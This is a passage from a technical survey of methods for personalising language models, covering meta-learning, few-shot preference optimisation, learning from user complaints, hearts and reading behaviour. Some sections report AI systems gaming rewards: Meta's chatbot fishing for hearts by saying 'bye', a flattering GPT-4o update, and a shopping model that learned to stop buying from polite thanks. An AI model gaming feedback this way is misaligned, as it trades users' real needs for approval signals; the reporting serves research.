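Even three choices per person don't fully determine the distribution of tastes. Suppose that about 20% of people pick short 95% of the time, another 20% do so 15% of the time, and the remaining 61% do so 55% of the time (the shares are rounded). This population produces exactly the same pattern of one, two or three choices as the population with two types. In general, k choices of this kind per person determine only the first k moments of the distribution of tastes, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k, where p is a person's chance of picking short. These two populations have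 the same first three moments, but a fourth choice distinguishes them, since 21% of people split their four choices evenly in the two-type population and 25% do in the three-type population.

For a new user who has picked short three times, the two accounts predict a fourth short choice with similar probabilities, 77% and 80%. If the user keeps picking short, the predictions move further apart, approaching 80% and 95%. A developer who wants to serve such users well needs longer records from some people, because the developer can't tell which account is right from records of three choices each, however many people they cover.

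Methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, such as DPO, have difficulties even with much richer data. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which every type of user labels every pair. They prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best single model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree, even though those pairs reveal how people differ. If four types each chose at random, they would disagree on seven pairs in eight. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but requires knowing which type each user belongs to.

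## Training a model to adapt from a handful of examples

LoRe and PReF learn their base scores from earlier users, but their developers decide how a new user's choices turn into weights. A system can also learn that step. Suppose a developer has ten comparisons from each of 10,000 people. Ten comparisons are too few to learn one person's tastes well, but each person's set can serve as a training exercise. The developer can hide four of the comparisons, have the system predict them from the other six, and correct it where it is wrong. Each exercise resembles the task of predicting a new user's preferences from a few examples.

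Meta-learning trains a model to adapt from a handful of examples. The model can learn which choices are informative, which preferences tend to occur together and how much to trust a single example. VPL's encoder, which converts a user's comparisons into a hidden variable, already learns this way.

### Adapting in the prompt or by gradient steps

A system can adapt to a user by reading her examples in its prompt. Training for this works as follows:

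1. Choose a training user and split her comparisons at random into examples and held-out comparisons.
2. Put the examples in the prompt, followed by a held-out request.
3. Adjust the model's parameters θ so that, given this prompt, it favours the answer she chose.
4. Repeat with other users and other splits.

The objective is to minimise, on average over users,

L(held-out comparisons | examples in the prompt; θ)

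After training, θ stays fixed, and a new user's examples simply go into the prompt.

The alternative changes some parameters for each user, starting from values w₀ that all users share:

1. Take a small step that lowers the loss on the user's examples: w_u = w₀ − α∇L_examples(w₀).
2. Measure the loss of w_u on her held-out comparisons.
3. Adjust w₀ so that this second loss falls, and repeat with other users.

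Here the objective is to minimise, on average over users,

L_held-out(w₀ − α∇L_examples(w₀))

Training searches for a starting point from which one small update adapts the model to most users. This may not be the starting point that suits the average user best. For a new user, the system makes only that small update and stores the result.

Adapting in the prompt lets the model use a new example immediately, but it makes every request longer. Eight comparisons, each between two 250-word answers, add 4,000 words. Adapting with gradient steps requires storing only a few numbers per user, and using them takes almost no extra computation.

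### One user's four comparisons

Suppose a user has made these four choices and now asks whether she should pay more into her pension.

| Request | Answer she chose | Answer she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| When is the last train? | Two lines | A full page |
| How do governments measure inflation? | An everyday example | A formula, equally long |
| Write an email declining an invitation | Three sentences | Two paragraphs |
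| How does a mortgage work? | A long explanation in plain words | A short one full of technical terms |

A model that adapts in the prompt receives the text of all eight answers, marked as preferred or rejected, followed by the pension question. It can infer with fair confidence that she likes plain language, but her preference about length is harder to infer. She may generally like short answers but accept a longer one to avoid jargon, or she may want short answers for errands and full explanations of things she is trying to understand. Both explanations fit her choices equally well, but they lead to different answers about the pension. Only other people's data can show which is more common. That data can also show that her first choice reveals little about her, because almost everyone wants a short answer about train times.

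A gradient step does the same thing numerically. Suppose there are two base scores, brevity and plainness, and the answers in each pair differ by one unit on each relevant score. Most training users slightly preferred longer answers and clearly preferred plain ones, so the starting weights are −0.2 and 0.6. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the step adds α(1 − p)d to the weights for each comparison, where p is the probability the starting weights gave to her choice and d is the chosen answer's scores minus the rejected answer's. Her choice of the short email had a lower probability (p = 0.45) than her mortgage choice (p = 0.69), so it raises the brevity weight more than the mortgage choice lowers it. With α at 0.5, the new weights are 0.2 and 0.9. The predicted chance that she prefers the shorter of two equally plain answers rises from 45% to 55%.

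### From survey answers to chatbot answers

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO), applied adaptation in the prompt to opinion surveys. A language model turns each survey question and possible answer into an embedding. A separate transformer takes some of these embeddings, along with a group's preference for each answer, and predicts the group's preferences on other questions. The order of the examples doesn't affect its predictions.

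With 15 or 20 questions as examples, GPO beat the next-best method by an average of 7.1% for US demographic groups and 8.4% for countries. A language model without such training made worse predictions for US groups when its prompt included examples than when it had none. GPO also made the best predictions for individuals, using 12 of a person's answers to predict 18 others on the same topic. But the task was to predict choices among fixed options, whereas a chatbot has to write its answers.

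Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, trained a language model with three billion parameters to do that. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimisation. Its objective is the one given above for adaptation in the prompt, with a loss that resembles DPO's. Let h be the logarithm of how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer, minus the same quantity for the rejected answer, both with the user's examples in the prompt. The loss is

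(h − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. The IPO loss also penalises values of h above the target 1/(2β), which limits how strongly the model favours an answer when the training choices all agree.

In a second version, the model writes a description of the user before it answers. Singh and colleagues generated several descriptions from each simulated user's examples and trained the model to prefer those closer in meaning to the true one. One simulated user was a 53-year-old travel blogger who liked spontaneous adventures and valued long-term financial security. The model described someone who prized human connection, nature and personal growth over material wealth. The description captured some of her interests, missed the blog and arguably got her attitude to money wrong. Some error is unavoidable, because eight two-way choices can distinguish at most 256 (2⁸) kinds of user. The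 model has to fill in the rest from what it learned about other users.

### Over a million synthetic choices

No public dataset contains enough real people for this training, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate about 1.38 million examples. The simulated users wanted film and book reviews in a particular tone, explanations suited to their education, or answers to everyday questions. The group with everyday questions contained 1,500 personas.

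The researchers wanted varied data, but sampling one model repeatedly gave nearly identical answers, with an average similarity of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is identical. They instead had a model list different viewpoints on each question, such as a museum visit or a hike for a free weekend, and had several models write an answer from each viewpoint. This reduced the similarity to 0.71.

They also wanted users to be consistent, so that the examples would help predict the held-out choices. The model that made the choices saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where the order changed its choice. Many personas contained nothing relevant to a given question, so a model picked an answer at random and added a line to the persona that would explain the choice. This also gave personas some tastes that their age or nationality wouldn't suggest. The researchers regenerated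 data when users disagreed too much, because a model can apply what it learned from one user to another only if the two users have something in common.

The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as the judge and given the persona, preferred each system's answers to the original model's. The questions and users were new.

| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's examples in its prompt | 63.2% |
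| VPL | 67.3% |
| Pooled model trained with IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true persona | 90.9% |

The pooled model's win rate was 72.4%, so more than half of FSPO's improvement over the original model was possible without any information about the user. FSPO's win rate rose with the number of examples, from 65.7% with one to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. With four examples, it did no better than the pooled model.

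For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through the platform Prolific. Each participant first chose between answers to nine questions. For 11 more questions, they compared two answers, one from FSPO, which used their earlier choices, and one from another model. The researchers matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints. Participants preferred FSPO's answer 68.2% of the time against the original model and 72.3% of the time against a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same dataset.

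These results show that people liked the answers of a model trained on synthetic choices, but not whether the answers suited the individual, because the study left out the pooled model. With simulated users, the pooled model beat the original 72.4% of the time, so the 68.2% win rate with people could in principle come from general improvement alone.

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignX, a synthetic dataset of similar size, with 1.3 million examples. According to Guan and colleagues, AI did the ranking, using 90 dimensions of needs, values and interests. The paper uses the dataset to train models with two methods. One answers directly from information about the user. The other first estimates the user's preferences and then answers, much as FSPO writes a description. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over existing methods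 on four benchmarks, and says that the methods can handle limited user data and new kinds of preference.

A follow-up system, AlignXada, adapts a user's stored profile to each task. This could keep a user's preference for bullet points in emails from shortening advice on pensions. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adapted profiles beat the originals in 33 of 39 combinations of task and model, by 3.8 points on average, with 23% of the tokens.

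### A learned starting point

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient steps to the factor model. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), learns the base scores and starting weights together, then uses a new user's examples to adjust only the weights. Using more than two base scores brought no noticeable gain.

Cai and colleagues also changed the objective to protect users whom the model predicts badly. Instead of counting everyone's held-out loss equally, they multiply each user's loss L by

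σ((L − τ)/γ)

where σ is the logistic function, τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of the users from the easier half, and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

The experiments tested the method on real people's choices, and half of the users were unseen during training. On PRISM, these unseen users supplied about three conversations each for adaptation, and on Reddit TL;DR they supplied 50 comparisons. All the results in the table below build on the same existing reward model.

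| Accuracy for unseen users | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training user | TL;DR, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Pooled model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

On PRISM, pooled training added 4.7 points and MRM another 0.7. (MRM's headline figure of 65.2% uses a newer underlying reward model, which the pooled model didn't get.) The learned starting point helped, since fitting each user's weights without it lowered accuracy to 63.1%, below the pooled model. But the personal adjustment seems to have been small, because on PRISM MRM took only one step per user, with a learning rate of 0.001. That leaves the weights very close to where they started, so the adjustment can change predictions much only if the base scores are large.

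All the methods in this comparison improved as new users supplied more examples. GPO and VPL benefited from just a few examples, whereas LoRe needed more before it improved noticeably. MRM was the most accurate throughout.

The objective for hard users raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of unseen PRISM users slightly, from 37.2% to 37.9%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because this group was selected for having the worst results. If a model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had 18 independent test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 45%. Some of these users may also be inconsistent. When Cai and colleagues concentrated training on the hardest 10% of users, overall accuracy fell and accuracy for those users did not improve.

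FSPO's reported accuracy on PRISM is 82.8%, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. This 21-point gain needs an explanation, since other methods gain only one or two points. In their brief account, Singh and colleagues don't say whether they kept comparisons from the same prompt together when separating examples from test questions. If they didn't, the examples could reveal the answers, because someone who rated A above B and B above C must also have rated A above C.

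### Written criteria for each user

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that adapts to a user through its prompt and explains its scores. The model takes three of the user's past choices and the new request, describes what the user probably wants in this situation, and writes a weighted list of criteria. It then scores each answer against the list. For one PRISM participant's request for music, it gave helpfulness 30 points out of 100 and accuracy 20. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for immoral acts, it added a criterion worth 15 points for exploring several philosophical views.

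The model first learned to imitate evaluations by OpenAI's o3 that had been filtered for quality. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for scoring the user's chosen answer higher and for producing criteria that covered the user's preferences, either stated by the user or inferred by another model. The last stage added harder pairs.

The model can infer different criteria from the same three choices, so Zhang and colleagues have it write several sets of criteria and average the resulting scores, which they call test-time scaling. They also find users with similar inferred preferences, score the answers by those users' criteria, and add the average of these scores to the user's own average, so the similar users together count as much as the user.

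| Accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| One set of criteria for the user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 32 sets for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 sets for the user and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 8 sets from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

These are the filtered, contentious comparisons that Ryan and colleagues selected. Most of the benefit of scaling came from rereading the user's own choices. Adding similar users saved computation, since 24 sets then gave about the same accuracy as 32 sets of the user's own choices. Using 16 similar users instead of eight lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%.

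On Arena, versions of P-GenRM that used one, two, three and four past choices reached 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5%. A pooled model reached 67.2%, so P-GenRM needed three past choices to beat it. FSPO also needed several examples to beat a pooled model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, a benchmark of questions from the Stack Exchange websites, giving it only three of each user's past interactions. Six language models answered the questions, and three others graded the answers against criteria drawn from what each user had said they needed. P-GenRM's ranking of the six models had an average rank correlation of 0.638 with the graders' ranking, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a far larger general-purpose model. With six items, the smallest possible change in rank correlation is 0.057, so a lead of 0.019 averaged over three categories equals one such change in a single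 category. A model can also score well on this test by recognising which language models are generally better, which requires little knowledge of the user.

### Careless choices and synthetic habits

If the user with the four comparisons had clicked the longer email by accident, her brevity weight after the gradient step would be −0.3 instead of 0.2, and the predicted chance that she prefers the shorter answer would be 42% instead of 55%. A smaller step reduces the effect of a mistaken click but slows learning from genuine choices. Averaging many sets of criteria, as P-GenRM does, doesn't remove the error either, because every set is based on the same mistaken click.

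In principle, a model can learn through meta-learning how much to trust each example. If training users often contradict themselves, a model that relies too heavily on single examples will predict their held-out choices badly, and training will correct it. The model won't learn this from synthetic users who are too consistent. When Singh and colleagues filled in the personas, the average entropy of the simulated choices fell from 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, to 0.13, which is the entropy of someone who chooses one side of a comparison 97% of the time. By contrast, the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who repeated their comparisons picked the same side both times in 68% of cases, the rate expected of someone who chooses one side 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

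This difference greatly affects how much a choice should count. If a system is deciding which of two opposite tastes a user has, one choice justifies odds of about 32 to 1 when the user's choices match their taste 97% of the time, but only 4 to 1 when they match 80% of the time. A model trained only on the first kind of user would be far too confident about the second. To prevent this, developers could reverse some of the synthetic choices during training, at a rate based on how often real people change their minds.

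A model may also learn tendencies that its simulated users share. GPT-4o helped write FSPO's personas and also judged the final answers, so part of the 82.6% win rate may reflect GPT-4o's predictions of what such a persona would like. People in the human study liked the answers too, which reduces this worry but can't show whether FSPO had learned their individual tastes. To test that directly, each participant could compare an answer based on her own nine choices with one based on someone else's.

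## Reading preferences from what users do in ordinary use

A system that adapts from a few examples still needs those examples, and most people rarely rate answers. But users often write back because an answer was wrong, too long or not what they meant. They also edit drafts (the evidence CIPHER uses), click hearts, scroll and stop reading.

A developer can pool this behaviour across users to improve a shared model, or keep it separate by user to learn what each person likes. Most of the research pools it, which can improve the shared model without learning anything about individuals.

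### Finding feedback in follow-up messages

Estimates of how often users give feedback depend on what counts as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* labelled every follow-up message in 109 public conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. In the conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs from a free chatbot, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports dissatisfaction in only 12% of a much larger set of WildChat conversations, and satisfaction in 5%. The first paper's figures are probably higher partly because it counts rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback.

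To extract feedback, a language model reads the whole conversation, ignores ordinary messages such as new questions, and sorts the rest into types. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, use five:

| Type | Example | What a system can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased request | "Actually, I wanted..." | The answer missed the point |
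| Correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | What the answer should have contained |
| Complaint without a correction | "That is incorrect" | Something was wrong |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | The user has doubts |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | The user was pleased, or polite |

People agree fairly well on these labels. Two annotators of the 109 conversations reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 on the detailed types, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini did much worse on the same conversations. It found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback. A stronger model would presumably do better, but any system that learns from extracted feedback also learns from the extraction errors.

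### Complaints anyone might make and requests from one person

Some feedback may help with personalisation but shouldn't change the answers other people get. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then writes that it should be vegan. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether acting on each real complaint would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. It found that 47.9% would, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts.

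Much of the other half may therefore be personal. The instructions told the model to exclude subjective comments, such as "Make it shorter", and requests that depend on the user's circumstances. These comments are the most useful ones for personalising a system, but not all of them reveal lasting preferences. A user may ask for a vegan recipe only because a friend is coming to dinner.

One message can contain both kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and compare each part with the original request. They label a part Fix if every fully correct answer to the request must satisfy it, Spec if only some correct answers would, and Null otherwise. The model learns nothing from Null parts. Suppose a user asks for 200 words on pensions, gets 400, and replies: "That's twice what I asked for. Could you use an everyday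 example? And write me a poem about cats." The complaint about length is Fix, the request for an everyday example is Spec, and the request for a poem is Null.

The method uses the Fix parts to train an add-on that changes the model's default answers. It uses the Spec parts to train a second add-on, which learns when an optional change would help. The second add-on receives only the request and the draft answer, so it can learn that explanations of pensions often benefit from an everyday example, but not that a particular user likes such examples. A personalised system could instead train the shared model on the Fix parts and store the Spec parts in the user's record.

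### The dispute over whether the feedback helps

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found follow-up messages to be noisy training data. The researchers took requests whose answers had drawn a complaint and used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers, either from the request alone or from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table shows the results of training on 20,000 WildChat conversations per condition.

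| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a better model. Using the complaints increased MT-Bench scores further but lowered WildBench scores, in Vicuna's case to below where it started. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows these requests less closely. Personal requests could have the same effect. If one user's complaint turns a pasta recipe into a vegan one, training teaches the model to give vegan recipes to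 everyone who asks for pasta.

Praise was also an unreliable sign of what users prefer. In logs from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, much of the praise was for complying when users tried to get the model to break its safety rules.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful but the usual way of comparing answers hides its value. They had two models revise faulty answers with and without feedback. In the first test, they had one of these models, Gemini 3 Flash, plant errors in good answers and write the feedback on them. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. The second test used 1,000 real complaints that had passed the filter for relevance to all users.

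| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Vague feedback helped less. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors it fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. Explaining how to fix the error raised that share by 9 points for Gemini and 32 for Qwen.

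A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. For real complaints, it more often preferred the revision written without feedback. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in tone and formatting, which were more common in revisions made without feedback and which the judge seemed to reward. They also found that models have trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the correct one 88% of the time if it had fixed the error itself without feedback, and 72% if it had needed the feedback.

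The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong, but the evidence from real complaints is weaker. For those, a model judged whether the revision had done what the user asked, which favors revisions written with the user's request in view. Human verdicts also agreed only weakly with the model's on real complaints, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The figures of 34% and 54% depend on the model's verdicts, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be cases where the problem wasn't fixed. Still, the judge does miss real improvements, since it chose the corrected version of Gemini's answers only 55% of the time for planted errors.

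The two papers also answer different questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that feedback helps a model repair the answer the user complained about. They didn't train a model on it, so they didn't test whether it improves answers to other requests, as the earlier paper did. Nor does their explanation easily cover all the earlier results. In one comparison on LMSYS data, the reward model acting as judge could see the complaint, yet it preferred the answer that used the complaint only 48% of the time. (It was an older reward model and may simply have judged badly.)

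### Training the shared model on complaints

Two later methods did get general improvements from follow-up messages. DRIFT treats the answer that drew a complaint as the rejected answer in a pair. The model being trained writes the preferred answer after reading the complaint and an instruction to improve. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model writes new answers for the next round. After two rounds on about 11,000 complaints, WildBench scores rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 58.3 for a 14-billion-parameter one. In the earlier study, the complaints had lowered scores on this benchmark.

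DRIFT's gain may not come entirely from the complaints. Older ChatGPT models wrote the rejected answers, so DRIFT also trains a newer model to prefer its own answers to theirs. In the same experiments, a rival method called SPIN trained the seven-billion-parameter model towards old answers that users had liked, and the model's score fell to 37.9. We would expect both results if the old answers were generally worse, whether or not users complained. Using old answers that nobody had complained about as the rejected answers would help to separate the two explanations.

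Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't classify the messages at all. Their method calculates how the follow-up message changes the probability of each word in the original answer. For the i-th word (strictly, token) of an answer y to a conversation x, followed by the user's message o, the training signal is

A_i = log P(y_i | x, o, earlier words) − log P(y_i | x, earlier words)

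In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user points out that they wanted only YES or NO. Given that message, the model assigns lower probabilities to the words after "YES". If one word's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, its training signal is ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.8, and training makes that word less likely. A follow-up unrelated to the answer should barely change the probabilities, so the model should learn little from it.

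Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9 and slightly improved its results on the other benchmarks. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

Like DRIFT, this training pooled everyone's messages. The same calculation could adapt a separate copy or add-on to one person, and Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested continual adaptation to simulated users with different preferences. The benchmark gains above aren't evidence that the method works for individual users, because a model can improve on AlpacaEval by learning only from complaints that are useful to everyone, such as the one about ignoring "YES or NO".

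### Optimising for hearts

Meta is one of the few companies to have published a live test of training on users' reactions. Han and colleagues there used the hearts that users leave on about 0.1% of messages. They chose hearts because these correlated with continued use. New users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up.

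They trained a reward model on a million answers to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. They then trained new versions of the chatbot with this reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The table compares two of these versions with one trained without the heart reward.

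| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means that about 128 messages in 100,000 got a heart instead of 100. The chatbot achieved this mostly by becoming more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also learned to fish for hearts. Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, and the version with a weight of 0.1 answered one user's greeting with a farewell. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said "bye" again and again when a user typed something unclear. (A better-known case of training that rewarded pleasing answers is the flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.)

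The reward model had no information about who left a heart, so the chatbot was not personalised. Every user got the more cheerful version, including those who would rather have a plain one. A system might learn more about individuals by comparing the answers each person hearted with the same person's other answers, but users left hearts on only 0.1% of messages, so the average user would have to receive 6,000 answers to leave six hearts.

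### Mouse movements and gaze

Even when users give no feedback, how they read the answers can indicate which ones they prefer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded where 59 online workers moved their mouse and, through their webcams, roughly where they looked. The workers asked questions about topics of their choice and judged the answers. In 695 side-by-side comparisons of two answers, reward models that used only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, while a simple classifier that also used reading behaviour was right 64% of the time. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

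The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons on which they then tested the classifier. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%. Removing the mouse data lowered accuracy more than removing the gaze data, largely because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. Mouse data is also easier for developers to collect, since a website can record it without a camera.

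The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a form of DPO. On a ten-point scale, a language-model judge scored the answers 0.12 points higher after training with text-based predictions and 0.35 points higher with predictions that also used mouse data. Adding gaze data to both reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is imprecise.

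Again, the classifier learned one rule for everyone. Reading styles varied widely. Some people read steadily to the end, some went back over what they had read, and some barely read the answer. Adding information about which of the five most active workers was reading didn't improve the classifier's predictions, even though a long pause probably means different things for a slow reader and a fast one. This is a weak test because there were so few comparisons. A personal version would also need a long record of how someone moves and reads, and Chang and colleagues warn that companies might collect such data without consent.

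### Averaging one user's corrections

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, do keep each user's feedback separate. Their method uses the language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it writes. In each of a user's past conversations, it records the average hidden state during the first answer (h_first) and during the last answer (h_last), after the user has asked for changes. The user's preference direction v is the average difference over all her conversations:

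v = average of (h_last − h_first)

When she makes a new request, the system adds a small multiple of v to the hidden state as the model writes. The model's weights stay the same, and the prompt doesn't need to include a profile or old messages. The method assumes that topic-specific changes mostly cancel out in the average, while changes she repeatedly asks for remain. If she keeps asking for less jargon, v should push new answers towards plain language, even on topics she has never discussed.

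Wang and colleagues tested UPSHIFT with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each user held 60 four-round conversations with the model. A language model given the user's profile then compared answers on ten new topics. The best version of UPSHIFT raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605, which implies that it would win about 80% of direct comparisons with the original model.

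But much of the gain may have little to do with the individual. For five of the users, the researchers also tried directions taken from other people. The user's own direction was better by only 32 to 105 points, depending on the model and settings, which implies that it would win about 55% to 65% of comparisons with another person's direction. The rest of the gain over the ordinary model probably comes from changes that most of these users asked for after a first answer. A developer could build those changes into the shared model without keeping anyone's history.

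The method also needs a lot of conversation. Sixty conversations of four rounds contain about 240 user messages, which would take the average engineer in Nam, Salawa and Chandra's study about five months to send. A single direction can't represent a preference that depends on the task. If a user repeatedly asks for shorter emails and fuller explanations of pensions, the two changes partly cancel, and the remainder affects both kinds of answer.

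### When to ignore a reaction

A system that learns from one person's reactions has few of them, so misreading one can do lasting damage. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with a small model (0.6 billion parameters) that shopped for a simulated user. The model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the model's score on held-out tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose at first but fell to 27 after two weeks.

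Kongsilp then had a separate model judge each attempt from the user's reaction alone. The second version of this judge mistook polite thanks for approval. For example, after the model failed to buy any shoes, one simulated user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five models trained with this judge learned from such cases on the first night and almost completely stopped buying things.

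The third version follows a stricter rule. It first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then how good the result was. It learns nothing from thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging or silence, or if it isn't confident enough of either answer. On recorded reactions, this reduced the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the judge mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. (The instructions for labelling its training data included an example very close to one of the earlier failures, so the test wasn't fully independent.)

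Four of the five models trained with the stricter judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although almost everything they learned from was a real success. They found about two usable lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the outcomes. Kongsilp did not establish why they declined. Having few lessons may not fully explain it, since some models in another experiment kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

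The rule can't help when users don't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking. They thanked it sincerely for work it hadn't done, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures.

These experiments measured whether the model completed tasks, not whether it learned a person's tastes. The second problem should be smaller for tastes. A user's reactions are better evidence of what she likes than of what is true, because she knows whether she found an explanation of pensions too long but may not know whether it is correct. Still, reading reactions cautiously leaves fewer examples to learn from. The stricter judge learned from only 10% to 13% of the successful attempts, because the simulated users seldom gave a clear yes.

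## Asking for more feedback, or predicting it

Interpreting a user's reactions cautiously leaves a system with few reliable judgements. A developer can ask her for more, usually by having her choose between two answers, or have a model predict the judgements she never gave. Prediction takes none of her time, but it relies on what the system has already inferred, while asking her produces new evidence.

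### Choosing what to ask

The earlier example had two equally common types of user. Type A users prefer short answers 80% of the time and plain language 90% of the time, while type B users prefer them 30% and 40% of the time. A question's value is how much the reply reduces uncertainty about the user's type on average. That uncertainty starts at one bit. Asking users to choose between a short and a long answer removes 0.19 bits, and asking them to choose between plain and technical language removes 0.21. If both types are equally likely to prefer the same option, the question removes no uncertainty, however strongly the user feels about it. PReF chooses its questions on a similar principle.

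*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that searches a fixed pool of answers to one request, such as 20 candidates, for the one the user would like best. It keeps track of every set of preference weights that fits the user's choices so far. For each comparison, it shows the user the answer that scores highest under its current estimate of the weights and the answer that could beat it by the widest margin under any weights not yet ruled out. It stops when no other answer could be more than slightly better than the top one.

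This set shrinks slowly if the method allows for inconsistent choices, as the Bradley-Terry model does. UserAlign treats every choice as correct, so a choice of A over B rules out all weights under which B scores higher. It therefore needs many fewer questions, but one careless click can rule out the user's true weights. Pădurean and colleagues argue that preferences are usually clear and stable within a short session on one task.

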